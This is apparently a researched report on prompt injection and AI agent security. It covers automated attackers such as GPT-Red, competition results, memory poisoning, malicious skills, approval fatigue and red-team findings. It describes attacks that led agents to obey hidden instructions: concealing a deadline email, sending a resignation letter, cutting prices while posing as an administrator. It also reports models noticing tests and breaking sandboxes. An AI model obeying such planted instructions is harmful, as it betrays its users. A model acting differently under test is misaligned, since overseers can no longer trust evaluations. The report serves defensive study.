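Training accounts for only part of that gap. Wallace and colleagues found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and considerably better when it could practise on the target. GPT-Red could also practise on the target, and did so more. During training, it sometimes also saw a full record of the defender's actions and the probabilities behind the defender's choice of words, which few outsiders would have. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since a person may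 think of a scenario or a kind of attack that it would miss.

OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real system, a vending machine in its office that an AI agent runs as a small business. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, then attacked the live agent. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order. In the attack the paper describes, GPT-Red posed as a trusted administrator. Testers found this harm in a deployed product, but one machine in the developer's office is a small sample.

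OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to the announcement, the resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, in which the attacker types into the conversation and tries to override the developer's instructions. This figure can't be compared with the 84%, which is for indirect injection and is a share of scenarios rather than an average over attempts. The closest comparable result for indirect injection comes from a rerun of the competition scenarios, in which GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%.

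GPT-5.6 did worse on harder tests, which used some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks and some whole types of task that Wallace and colleagues had kept out of the training data. It resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these attacks, depending on the set. They warn that errors and ambiguities in the tests keep any model from a perfect score, so part of the shortfall may come from the tests rather than the model. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and requests for forbidden content, so its failure to break a model in those areas would be weaker evidence that the model is safe there.

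For all these numbers, OpenAI trained both the attacker and the models it attacked, ran the tests and graded the results. OpenAI reasonably withholds GPT-Red because criminals would want it, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurements. The fall in GPT-Red's success rate from one OpenAI model to the next is good evidence that training a model against GPT-Red helps it resist GPT-Red. The tests did not measure how well GPT-5.6 would resist an equally strong attacker trained by someone else.

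### When more attacks train a weaker defence

GPT-Red's designers worried about repetitive attacks because attacks are also used as training material. A study by He and colleagues examined what happens when a developer collects as many attacks as possible. They ran two published attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, against two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-8B, on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. PISmith also collected slightly more working attacks than RL-Hammer against Llama-8B.

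The researchers then retrained each model on each set of attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having it imitate correct behaviour. They tested the retrained models on 40 new tasks with three kinds of attack that neither set included. The table shows the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful attack, converted from percentages.

| Model and training | Hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
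|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

Training on the larger set of successful attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four settings. In two of those three, the difference is only one or two tasks. In the third, the gap between 11 and 19 is about 1.9 standard errors if the two results are treated as independent, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The experiment refutes the assumption that more successful attacks always make better training data, but it does not show that larger sets are generally worse.

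He and colleagues think the extra attacks were mostly rewordings. Both attackers had incentives to vary their output, but these were based on wording, and RL-Hammer's creators had already found that RL-Hammer could satisfy them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To test this, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack worked, reduced the descriptions to a small set of basic strategies, and scored how well those strategies explained attacks from another source. For both attackers, this score stopped rising early in training.

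They then built an attacker that earns an extra reward when a working attack uses a strategy not yet in the collection. Models trained on its attacks had the lowest hijacking rate in all four settings, between 2.5% and 20%. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because the new collection was also the largest of the three. They acknowledge that nobody has checked the strategy grader against human judgement. *AutoPI* instead addresses repetition by working through a fixed catalogue of techniques and recording how much of it the attacks have covered. This reveals untried techniques only if they are in the catalogue.

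### From one attempt to many

A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk, because attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 0.5%, a single malicious email to an assistant will probably fail, but the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%. At OpenAI's 0.05%, the chance would be about 10% for 200 attempts and about 39% for 1,000.

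The formula is correct only if every scenario is equally vulnerable. Suppose instead that each attempt has a 5% chance of success in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine. The average success rate is still 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario now have only about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, because success is nearly certain in the weak scenario and impossible in the others. An attacker who knows which scenario is weak needs only 14 attempts for a better than even chance, and one who doesn't know can try them all. Publishing only the average hides this difference, so the results for each scenario are worth having.

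The January 2025 evaluation shows the same effect in real data. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, a summary by a company that makes tools for AI developers, reports that repeating the attacks several times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If each try had had a 57% chance of success in every scenario, two tries would have raised the rate to 82% and three to 92%. The smaller increase suggests that the attacks failed nearly every time in some scenarios.

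Attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from failures improves with each try, so the formula gives too low a figure. A service that blocks an account after a few suspicious messages limits k, which can protect users better than a small reduction in p. A test report should state how many attempts were allowed and whether the attacker could see the results and revise.

Chance can also strongly affect the results of small tests. On Llama-8B, one of the search programs broke none of the 40 tasks after He and colleagues applied their full method. At the usual 95% confidence level, the program's true success rate could still be as high as 7%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 tasks with no successful attack.

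### Low rates that mislead

Zhu and Yang point out that low measured risk in a weaker agent may only mean that it could not have completed the malicious task. A defence can also lower measured risk by making an agent less able to do its tasks. In one test by He and colleagues, attacks on Qwen3-4B succeeded 0.24% of the time with PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags as suspicious, and 1.43% of the time with their own method. But the agent using PromptGuard completed only 16% of its users' tasks during the attacks, because the filter had discarded information it needed, while the agent using their method completed 58%. Most users would prefer the second agent, but a ranking by attack success rate alone would put it behind the first.

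Judges make mistakes as well, and these matter most when real successes are rare. If the true success rate is 0.5%, 20,000 attempts produce 100 successes and 19,900 failures. A judge that recognises every real success but wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would report 299 successes, 199 of them false, so the reported rate would be about three times the true one. If the true rate were 30%, the same judge would add only 140 false successes to 6,000 real ones, giving a reported rate of 30.7%.

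At a true rate of 0.05%, this judge would produce about twenty false successes for every real one, so a developer that reports such a rate needs a far more accurate judge. OpenAI checks many of its direct injections with ordinary programs, which can test exactly whether a secret number appears in a reply. When Wallace and colleagues reran the human attacks from the competition on GPT-5.6, the automatic grader marked one as a success, but a person checked it and found that the grader was wrong.

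The arithmetic above treats a judge's errors as random, but a trained attacker learns to trigger them, because it earns the same reward for fooling the judge as for fooling the defender. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers commonly exploited ambiguities in the instructions, where a reasonable reply would still count as a violation. A judge can also miss successful attacks, which makes a system look safer than it is. To estimate both kinds of error, people have to check a sample of the attacks reported as failures as well as those reported as successes.

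## How often do agents obey instructions hidden in what they read?

Published success rates for indirect prompt injection range from zero to more than 50%, depending on the model, the attack and the number of tries. The best current models resist most single attempts, but nobody has shown that any model resists them all.

### One stream of text

A language model reads its input as a single sequence of text. When a user asks an assistant to check their mail, the harness combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the inbox into that sequence. *Indirect Prompt Injection*, a guide by the security company Akamai, describes this mixing of trusted instructions with untrusted input as the core of the problem. The harness usually marks which text came from the user and which from a tool, and developers train models to take orders only from the user. But the model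 has only learned to do this most of the time, and nothing in the software enforces it. The model also can't ignore what it reads, because it needs the contents of the mail to answer the user's request.

Attackers can also imitate the markers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed the tactics used in a large public competition. Imitating the model's own reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 tactics they identified. When they retried successful attacks on other models, those with forged markers or fake user messages were among the most likely to work.

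In one of the competition's scenarios, a user asks an assistant whether any urgent emails have arrived. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns several messages. One concerns a contract deadline, and another looks like marketing but contains the attacker's instructions to mark the deadline email as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the assistant does both and gives the user a reassuring summary of the other mail. The deadline email no longer shows as unread, so the user has no reason to look for it. The extra step would appear in a record of the assistant's tool calls, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such records are too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

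### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan ran the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a competition with $40,000 in prizes, over three weeks in late 2025. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Gray Swan published the results in March 2026.

The organisers wrote 41 scenarios: 18 for agents that call tools, 15 for coding agents and eight for computer-use agents. Each scenario specified the user's request, where the attacker could write and the harmful action to provoke. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent carry out that action and keep any sign of it out of the final reply. A program checked the agent's actions, and a language model scored the reply. Nine scenarios used only one of these checks.

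Attackers succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results look much worse when counted by scenario. Of the 37 scenarios left after excluding four from a trial round, attackers succeeded at least once in 13 against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The headline rates also exclude harmful actions that the agent's reply revealed. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the concealment check in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5's replies passed in about 24% of such cases, so it must have carried out the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts, four times its headline rate. Concealment is essential to the harm of a missed deadline, but it matters less for stolen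 files, which are still lost if the user learns of the theft from the agent's report.

Attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on tool-calling agents, 3.1% on computer-use agents and 2.5% on coding agents. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did best because their scenarios used real transcripts, which may resemble the models' safety training data. If so, the low rate is due more to the test scenarios than to coding itself. The ranking of the three settings also varied between models. Dziemian and colleagues say that Opus 4.5 was the only model for which attacks did not succeed most often in tool use, but their figures show that this was also true of Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2% for computer use and 8.9% for tool use.

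More capable models were not reliably safer. Models with higher scores on the science test GPQA tended to have lower attack success rates (correlation −0.31), but with so few models this could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's family, the more capable models did do better, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

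### Attacks that work on other models

After the competition, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. These attacks had all worked at least once, so the success rates were much higher than in the competition. The rate was 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B, for instance, though still only 2.5% against Opus 4.5.

Attacks carried over from robust models to weaker ones much more than the reverse. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, 0% worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% on Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues infer that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that only an unusually strong attack gets past a robust model, and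 a strong attack tends to work on weaker models too, whatever it exploits. Under either explanation, anyone testing a weak model should include attacks found on robust ones.

The exact transfer rates are less certain. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, and participants could adapt an attack from one model to the next, which may have inflated the rates. An attack often failed even when the researchers repeated it on the model it had already broken.

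Some attacks worked across scenarios and models with hardly any changes. One participant used a template that presents the whole exchange as a simulation to write 63 nearly identical attacks, which succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An average success rate doesn't capture the danger that one person with a good template can attack many different products.

### How far the competition's rates apply

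The attackers could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, which is far more than a stranger would normally know. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off protective filters, and they disabled extended reasoning in most of the models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe the results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen in the real world.

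That bound is not firm, because OpenAI's automated attacker GPT-Red later succeeded far more often than the human competitors had on scenarios from the same competition. The competition also gave the agent only one turn to respond, so it did not test attacks that build up over several exchanges.

Effort was also uneven because participants chose their own models and scenarios, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. However, the organisers hid the models' names, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between the number of attackers and the success rate. The ranking of the models is therefore more trustworthy than their success rates.

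### The larger competition of 2025

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest, the Agent Red Teaming competition. In one month, participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models and caused more than 60,000 policy violations. About 3.3% of attempts succeeded, almost the same rate as in the Arena.

The match is a coincidence and does not show that agents failed to improve between the two contests. The earlier contest counted violations of an agent's policies whether or not the agent concealed them. It covered tool-calling agents but not coding or computer-use agents, and it used different scenarios and older models. Zou and colleagues also built a benchmark from the contest's data and report success rates near 100% across all the agents they tested. That figure can't be compared with the Arena's 0.5%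 to 8.5% either, because the Arena's rates count every attempt, including unrefined first tries. In the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou said that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models, so transfer between models was already a visible problem in 2025.

### Results for newer models

The AgentDojo benchmark is still a common source of figures. *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026) adapted it in November 2026 to compare Beam, the first open-weight model from the company Reflection, with ten other open-weight models. Each model faced 949 episodes in which one fixed message, planted in a tool's output and written as if it came from the user, asked for something harmful. The researchers then repeated the test after adding a short policy to the developer's instructions that the agent should treat tool outputs as data and ignore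 any instructions in them. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Hijacked without the policy | Hijacked with the policy | Users' tasks completed under attack, without the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 51.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 62.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 67.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 86.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |

The policy had little effect on normal use. When there was no attack, it changed the share of tasks completed by at most about five percentage points on this test. But the test used the same attack with and without the policy, so the result does not show how well the policy would work against an attacker who had read it.

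Reflection also commissioned Gray Swan to test Beam with Shade, an adaptive automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely worked, but persistent search could still find one that did in most scenarios, according to a summary that covers prompt injection together with three kinds of harmful request.

For closed models, the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Claude Opus 5's results on a Gray Swan benchmark for indirect prompt injection, taken from the model's July 2026 card.

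| Model | Developer | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

A single prompt injection attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic published this comparison and its own models did best, so independent replication would be valuable. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test included, but warned that it was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

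Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a constrained coding environment. When it operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. By July, no attack had succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent faces, zero successes in 129 would be compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 2%.

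Developers also differ widely in how much injection testing they disclose. Around the time of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, VentureBeat compared developers and found that Anthropic published injection tests for four settings and OpenAI for one, while Google published none for its Gemini 3 models. Later competition rounds could fill some of these gaps. Gray Swan has repeated the Arena several times in 2026, most recently in August, and has since opened a three-week contest against agents in the harnesses that companies deploy.

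Even the newest test results call for some caution. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, were more likely than any other recent Claude model to voice suspicion that they were being tested. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

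### Can training solve it?

Some evidence suggests that training helps agents resist these attacks. On the same benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded less than half as often against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, which is only about two months older. The Arena results also suggest that training accounts for much of the difference between models, and that developers can therefore make agents more resistant.

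OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red and reported large gains on its own tests, but on Gray Swan's benchmark GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than GPT-5.5. The defence may not have generalised well to attacks from another source. One benchmark isn't enough to settle this, but it does test the model against outside attacks, which a developer can't do with its own attacker.

OpenAI had already used a trained attacker to harden the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. Like GPT-Red, this attacker tested attacks on its target before choosing one. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the letter. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all Atlas users in December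 2025. The announcement didn't give the attacks' success rates before or after this training, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advised users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need, check each confirmation request and avoid broad instructions, such as telling it to handle all their email. Schneier goes further and thinks prevention is impossible in the general case, though he agrees that developers are getting much better at blocking specific attacks. One reader of his blog objected that the paper he relies on is about jailbreaks, and that a different architecture might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. That seems right in principle, but today's agents do not have such an architecture.

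The programmer Simon Willison holds a similar position. In June 2026, after 6,000 attempts to break one AI assistant had failed, Willison (2026) wrote that training did appear to make attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed. If future attacks were no better than those 6,000, fewer than 0.05% would probably succeed, but attackers have a strong incentive to improve their methods.

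A low success rate also offers less protection when an attack costs almost nothing to send. If a criminal emailed 100,000 people whose assistants obeyed 0.2% of the time, about 200 assistants would obey. The real number might well be lower, since the criminal would know less about each inbox than the testers knew about their scenarios. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text intended to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks. These reports are evidence that people are attempting these attacks outside tests, but they provide little information about how often the attempts succeed.

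Protection outside the model can therefore greatly reduce the share of attacks that succeed. When Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what agents can do and prevent untrusted text from controlling their next steps. For instance, an assistant could fix its list of permitted actions before it opens any mail. Microsoft's FIDES tracks where data came from and blocks actions that untrusted data should not influence, a technique called information-flow control (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). Anthropic states in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations an agent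 needs, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

An agent that can move money or delete records needs both training, which makes successful injections rarer, and limits on its actions, which reduce the damage an injection can do. Training alone is enough only if no attacker finds the remaining weakness, and the competitions give little reason to expect that.

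However, limits on an agent's powers would not have helped the user who missed the contract deadline. A mail assistant may reasonably have permission to mark messages as read, and it needs no permission to leave one out of a summary. Information-flow control would not easily prevent this either, because the emails are supposed to influence the summary. Protection depends on the model's judgement or on a simpler design in which the mail program itself lists every new message next to the assistant's summary.

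## What goes wrong in the tools, memory and permissions around an agent?

An agent can be unsafe even if its model never obeys a planted instruction, because attackers can exploit the software around the model. OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, had such a flaw when it spread rapidly in early 2026. Its control panel accepted connection details from a web link without checking them. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), a user who clicked a malicious link could give an attacker the token that controls the agent. The attacker could then loosen the settings that confined the agent and run commands on the user's computer. The attack did not depend on the model's judgement, so safer training would not have prevented it.

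Researchers at the security company depthfirst found the flaw (University of Toronto, *OpenClaw vulnerability notification*), and OpenClaw fixed it in a version released on 30 January 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026). A later copy of the public record, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), does not mark the flaw as known to have been exploited. This is only weak evidence that no attacker used it, because someone has to notice and confirm an attack before a flaw is marked that way.

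### Tools and plug-ins from strangers

A malicious supplier can hide instructions for the agent in a tool's description, from the start or after the user has come to trust the tool. Microsoft therefore advises companies to treat descriptions as code by verifying who published each tool, scanning its description for hidden instructions, and locking the version so that nothing changes unnoticed.

Honest suppliers also make mistakes. Microsoft counts 99 vulnerabilities published in 2025 for software related to the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Forkast's *The structural cost of the MCP security crisis* counts just over 40 by August 2026, so the two must be counting different sets of software. *Hunt Them All*, by Oliveira and Fiser of the security company Trend Micro, analysed more than 19,000 public repositories of MCP servers, the programs that offer tools to agents. Only 4.1% of the vulnerabilities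 that AI flagged were exploitable. Forkast reports an estimate, extrapolated from such a scan, that between 600 and 1,650 servers are exploitable, or roughly 3% to 9% of those scanned. These figures cover flaws that someone could exploit and do not show how many criminals have done so.

Criminals attacked OpenClaw's users through ClawHub, a marketplace for skills. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the company Koi Security had audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 listed other software as a prerequisite, and that software stole data from Apple computers. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February another security group had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts. Publishing a skill required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, so attackers could easily try again.

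Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, found a much lower rate in two other registries. Of the 98,380 skills they collected in January 2026, they confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16%, compared with 12% in Koi's audit. They counted a skill as malicious only after running it and reviewing its behaviour by hand, a strict standard that would miss some malicious skills. A single attacker was responsible for more than half of the 157. Because so few attackers produce so many of the malicious skills, the rate in any marketplace depends largely on whether one of them has targeted it.

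ClawHub responded by adding automatic screening, but Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, still found five malicious skills available there between February and May. Two installed programs that steal data, and a third evaded the scanners. The other two made money from the agent's behaviour. The first posed as a financial adviser and steered users towards links that earned its publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the recommendations after installation. The second had agents pool cryptocurrency so that its operator could buy a new token cheaply before everyone else. *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports that in June the European Union's cybersecurity service described another OpenClaw skill, which tricked developers and agents into running malicious installation steps.

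### Memory and long sessions

Many assistants save facts and preferences for later conversations. In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false fact or an instruction into that store, and the assistant later treats it as something the user wanted. A successful injection usually stops having an effect when the session ends, but one saved to memory can influence every later session until someone deletes the entry.

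Microsoft's red team attacked deployed agents for a year and saw both prompt injection and memory poisoning "at high frequency", often together. An instruction in an outside document gave the attackers access, and the agent's memory then kept that instruction active.

Ordinary businesses already use the technique for advertising. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft found 50 different prompts that tried to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source. They came from 31 companies, some of them in health and finance. Most of the prompts were hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a web page with AI. The researchers counted attempts, whether or not they worked, and their success varied between assistants and over time.

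Office assistants have the same weakness. Microsoft cites its own Microsoft 365 Copilot as an assistant whose saved memories persist between sessions. The company has added defences and says that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour, so some attacks had presumably worked before. Users can now inspect and delete what Copilot has saved, but this protects only people who think to look. A stricter design would ask the user before saving anything from outside material.

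A long session can cause similar trouble without permanent memory. Suppose an assistant reads a document in the morning that describes a new supplier as approved. In the afternoon, the user asks it to pay the outstanding invoices, and it skips the usual check on that supplier. Neither the document nor the payment looks suspicious on its own. Microsoft's testers found this kind of attack highly effective and hard to detect, because detection requires examining the whole session, which most of the systems could not do. Microsoft recommends recording where each piece of information came from and limiting how much outside material a session can accumulate.

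### Messages between agents

When several agents work together, a compromised one can impersonate the finance agent or send the coordinating agent a false message that a manager has approved a payment. Microsoft recommends giving each agent a cryptographic identity that others cannot forge, and never granting permissions based on an agent's own claims.

Signatures prove who sent a message but not whether it is true. A genuine finance agent that has read a forged invoice will still correctly sign a request to pay it. So the coordinator also needs to check important facts against a source the other agents cannot alter.

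### Stored credentials and NVIDIA's four faults

An agent that sends mail or edits files needs passwords or access tokens, and anyone who can steer the agent may be able to use them. Microsoft reported that more than 1,800 OpenClaw installations were leaking such credentials within the first week. Nobody has established how many of those credentials criminals took.

The company's red team describes six months of testing in NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*. Most of the agents were ones that people use through chat. When an agent proved exploitable, the testers typically saw the same four faults:

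- Missing access control: some agents held an individual employee's credentials but answered anyone authorised to use the internal network. An agent should respond only to approved users and have no more permissions than the person asking.
- Code execution: many agents can run general commands, so anyone who influences the model's output may be able to run programs. Companies should avoid such tools where possible, or confine them to an isolated environment and a short list of permitted commands.
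- Open network access: an agent that can connect to any address can send stolen data there. Companies should block outgoing connections by default and allow only those the job requires.
- Exposed secrets: testers found access tokens in files, command histories and settings that the agent could read. Companies should keep secrets in a separate program and issue short-lived credentials for one task at a time.

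No single control was enough. Blocking outgoing connections slowed the testers down, because they had to do everything through the agent. But they could still get agents to reveal secrets in the chat through a series of small requests. Keeping the secrets out of the agent's environment would have prevented this, because the agent couldn't have read them.

The most common defence the testers met was a written instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model to judge the first. They often got past it by saying they were administrators or were debugging the system. NVIDIA argues that ordinary software outside the model's control should enforce the limits instead, regardless of what anyone tells the agent.

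### When people approve too much

Developers often rely on human approval as the last safeguard. It was also the safeguard that Microsoft's testers defeated most consistently, "at very high frequency" in Microsoft's words. They used three methods:

- They exploited approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them.
- They influenced the model's decision about whether to ask at all, which was possible where the agent itself decided when an action needed approval.
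- They divided a harmful action into steps that each seemed too minor to need review.

In several tests, attacks that began with outside material led to serious results, such as data theft, with no human action after the user started the agent.

Fatigue is hard to avoid when malicious requests are rare. An employee who reviews 100 requests a day, one in a thousand of them malicious, will see about one malicious request every ten working days, among 999 harmless ones. Telling them to pay more attention is unlikely to help for long. Microsoft recommends using fixed rules to decide when approval is necessary and requiring stricter approval for actions that are hard to undo. The approval screen should describe the agent's next action based on the actual tool calls, because if the agent writes the description, an attacker who controls the agent also controls what the employee reads.

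In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first learned about the system's design or abilities, and often they only had to ask.

Microsoft's announcement gives these frequencies only in words. It doesn't say how many agents the team tested or how many each attack worked on, so "very high frequency" could mean six agents out of seven or 60 out of 100. As with other expert probing, the findings are good evidence that the weaknesses exist but don't provide a failure rate. NVIDIA also gives no counts for its four faults.

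The two teams' lists differ partly because they describe different attackers. NVIDIA's testers mostly talked directly to agents, often as if they were already inside the company's network, so weak access control was an obvious problem. Microsoft focuses more on attacks that arrive in outside material, which have to get past the approval step to do serious damage. A company that fixed only NVIDIA's four faults could still have an assistant that asks for approval so often that nobody reads the requests.

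### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Approvals and permissions usually apply to one action at a time, but harm can come from a combination of actions. Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to email the week's report to the client contact named in a shared document. The agent reads the document, looks up the contact, finds the report, exports it and sends it. The system allows every step, but because someone has tampered with the information passed between the services, an internal report leaves the company.

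The Meta researchers built a program to search for such combinations. It first lists what each tool needs before it can run and what it changes. It then links two tools if one's effect could meet the other's requirement, as when creating a file makes it possible to share one. To find a possible sequence, the program starts from a tool that could cause a chosen harm and follows the links backwards. Finally, a model writes a harmless request and a starting situation in which that sequence could go wrong.

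The test ran four models through 250 scenarios each, using 30 simulated services with 914 tools. The services included email, documents, payments and health records.

| Model acting as the agent | Scenarios that ended in harm |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% |

Of the 1,000 scenarios, 192 ended in harm. An earlier method, in which a model simply proposes sequences of tools, found 105 harmful scenarios. The new search also reached about three times as many different tools, which matters because people keep connecting their agents to new services.

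These rates do not show how often everyday requests go wrong, because the program designed the scenarios to cause harm. Its list of possible causes included attacks such as prompt injection, and it adapted the user's follow-up requests if nothing harmful happened at first. The results also depend heavily on who judges them. Jung and colleagues counted a scenario only if both Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol judged it harmful. Accepting either model's verdict would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points and at least tripled the rate for Opus 4.8. The ranking of the four models is uncertain because Opus 4.8 also wrote the scenarios and simulated the services, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged its own behaviour.

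It is better to control the result of the whole sequence, because checking each step more carefully would not prevent many of these failures. For example, a company could mark the report as internal and block any attempt to send it outside, whichever tools the agent used.

### Are these ordinary software faults?

Much of the evidence suggests that these are ordinary security problems. The OpenClaw flaw was a conventional web vulnerability, and security teams recommended all four of NVIDIA's controls long before language models existed. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% used a fake software requirement. It describes most of the collection as conventional malware packaged as skills. Two accounts had published 81% of the skills, so the sample mostly reflects the habits of a few criminals.

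Only twelve of the 703 skills (1.7%) tried to change the agent's goals, its identity or its decisions about whose instructions to follow, none of which ordinary software has. One rewrote the agent's stated purpose and told it to spread the new purpose to other agents.

But natural language plays a larger role than the small share suggests, because even the conventional malware often relied on written instructions to persuade the agent or its user to install it. Each part of an agent has an established protection, but language still causes a problem that the protection doesn't solve.

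| Part of the agent | What conventional security covers | What natural language adds |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party tools | Checking publishers, fixing versions and scanning for malware | A description with no harmful code can redirect the agent |
| Memory and sessions | Controlling which programs may write to stored data | The assistant itself saves an instruction from something it had permission to read |
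| Messages between agents | Proving who sent a message | A genuine agent can pass on a false claim that it believed |
| Credentials | Separate storage and short-lived tokens | An attacker can talk the agent into revealing or misusing what it can reach |
| Human approval | Requiring consent for risky actions | The agent can describe a harmful action in reassuring words |

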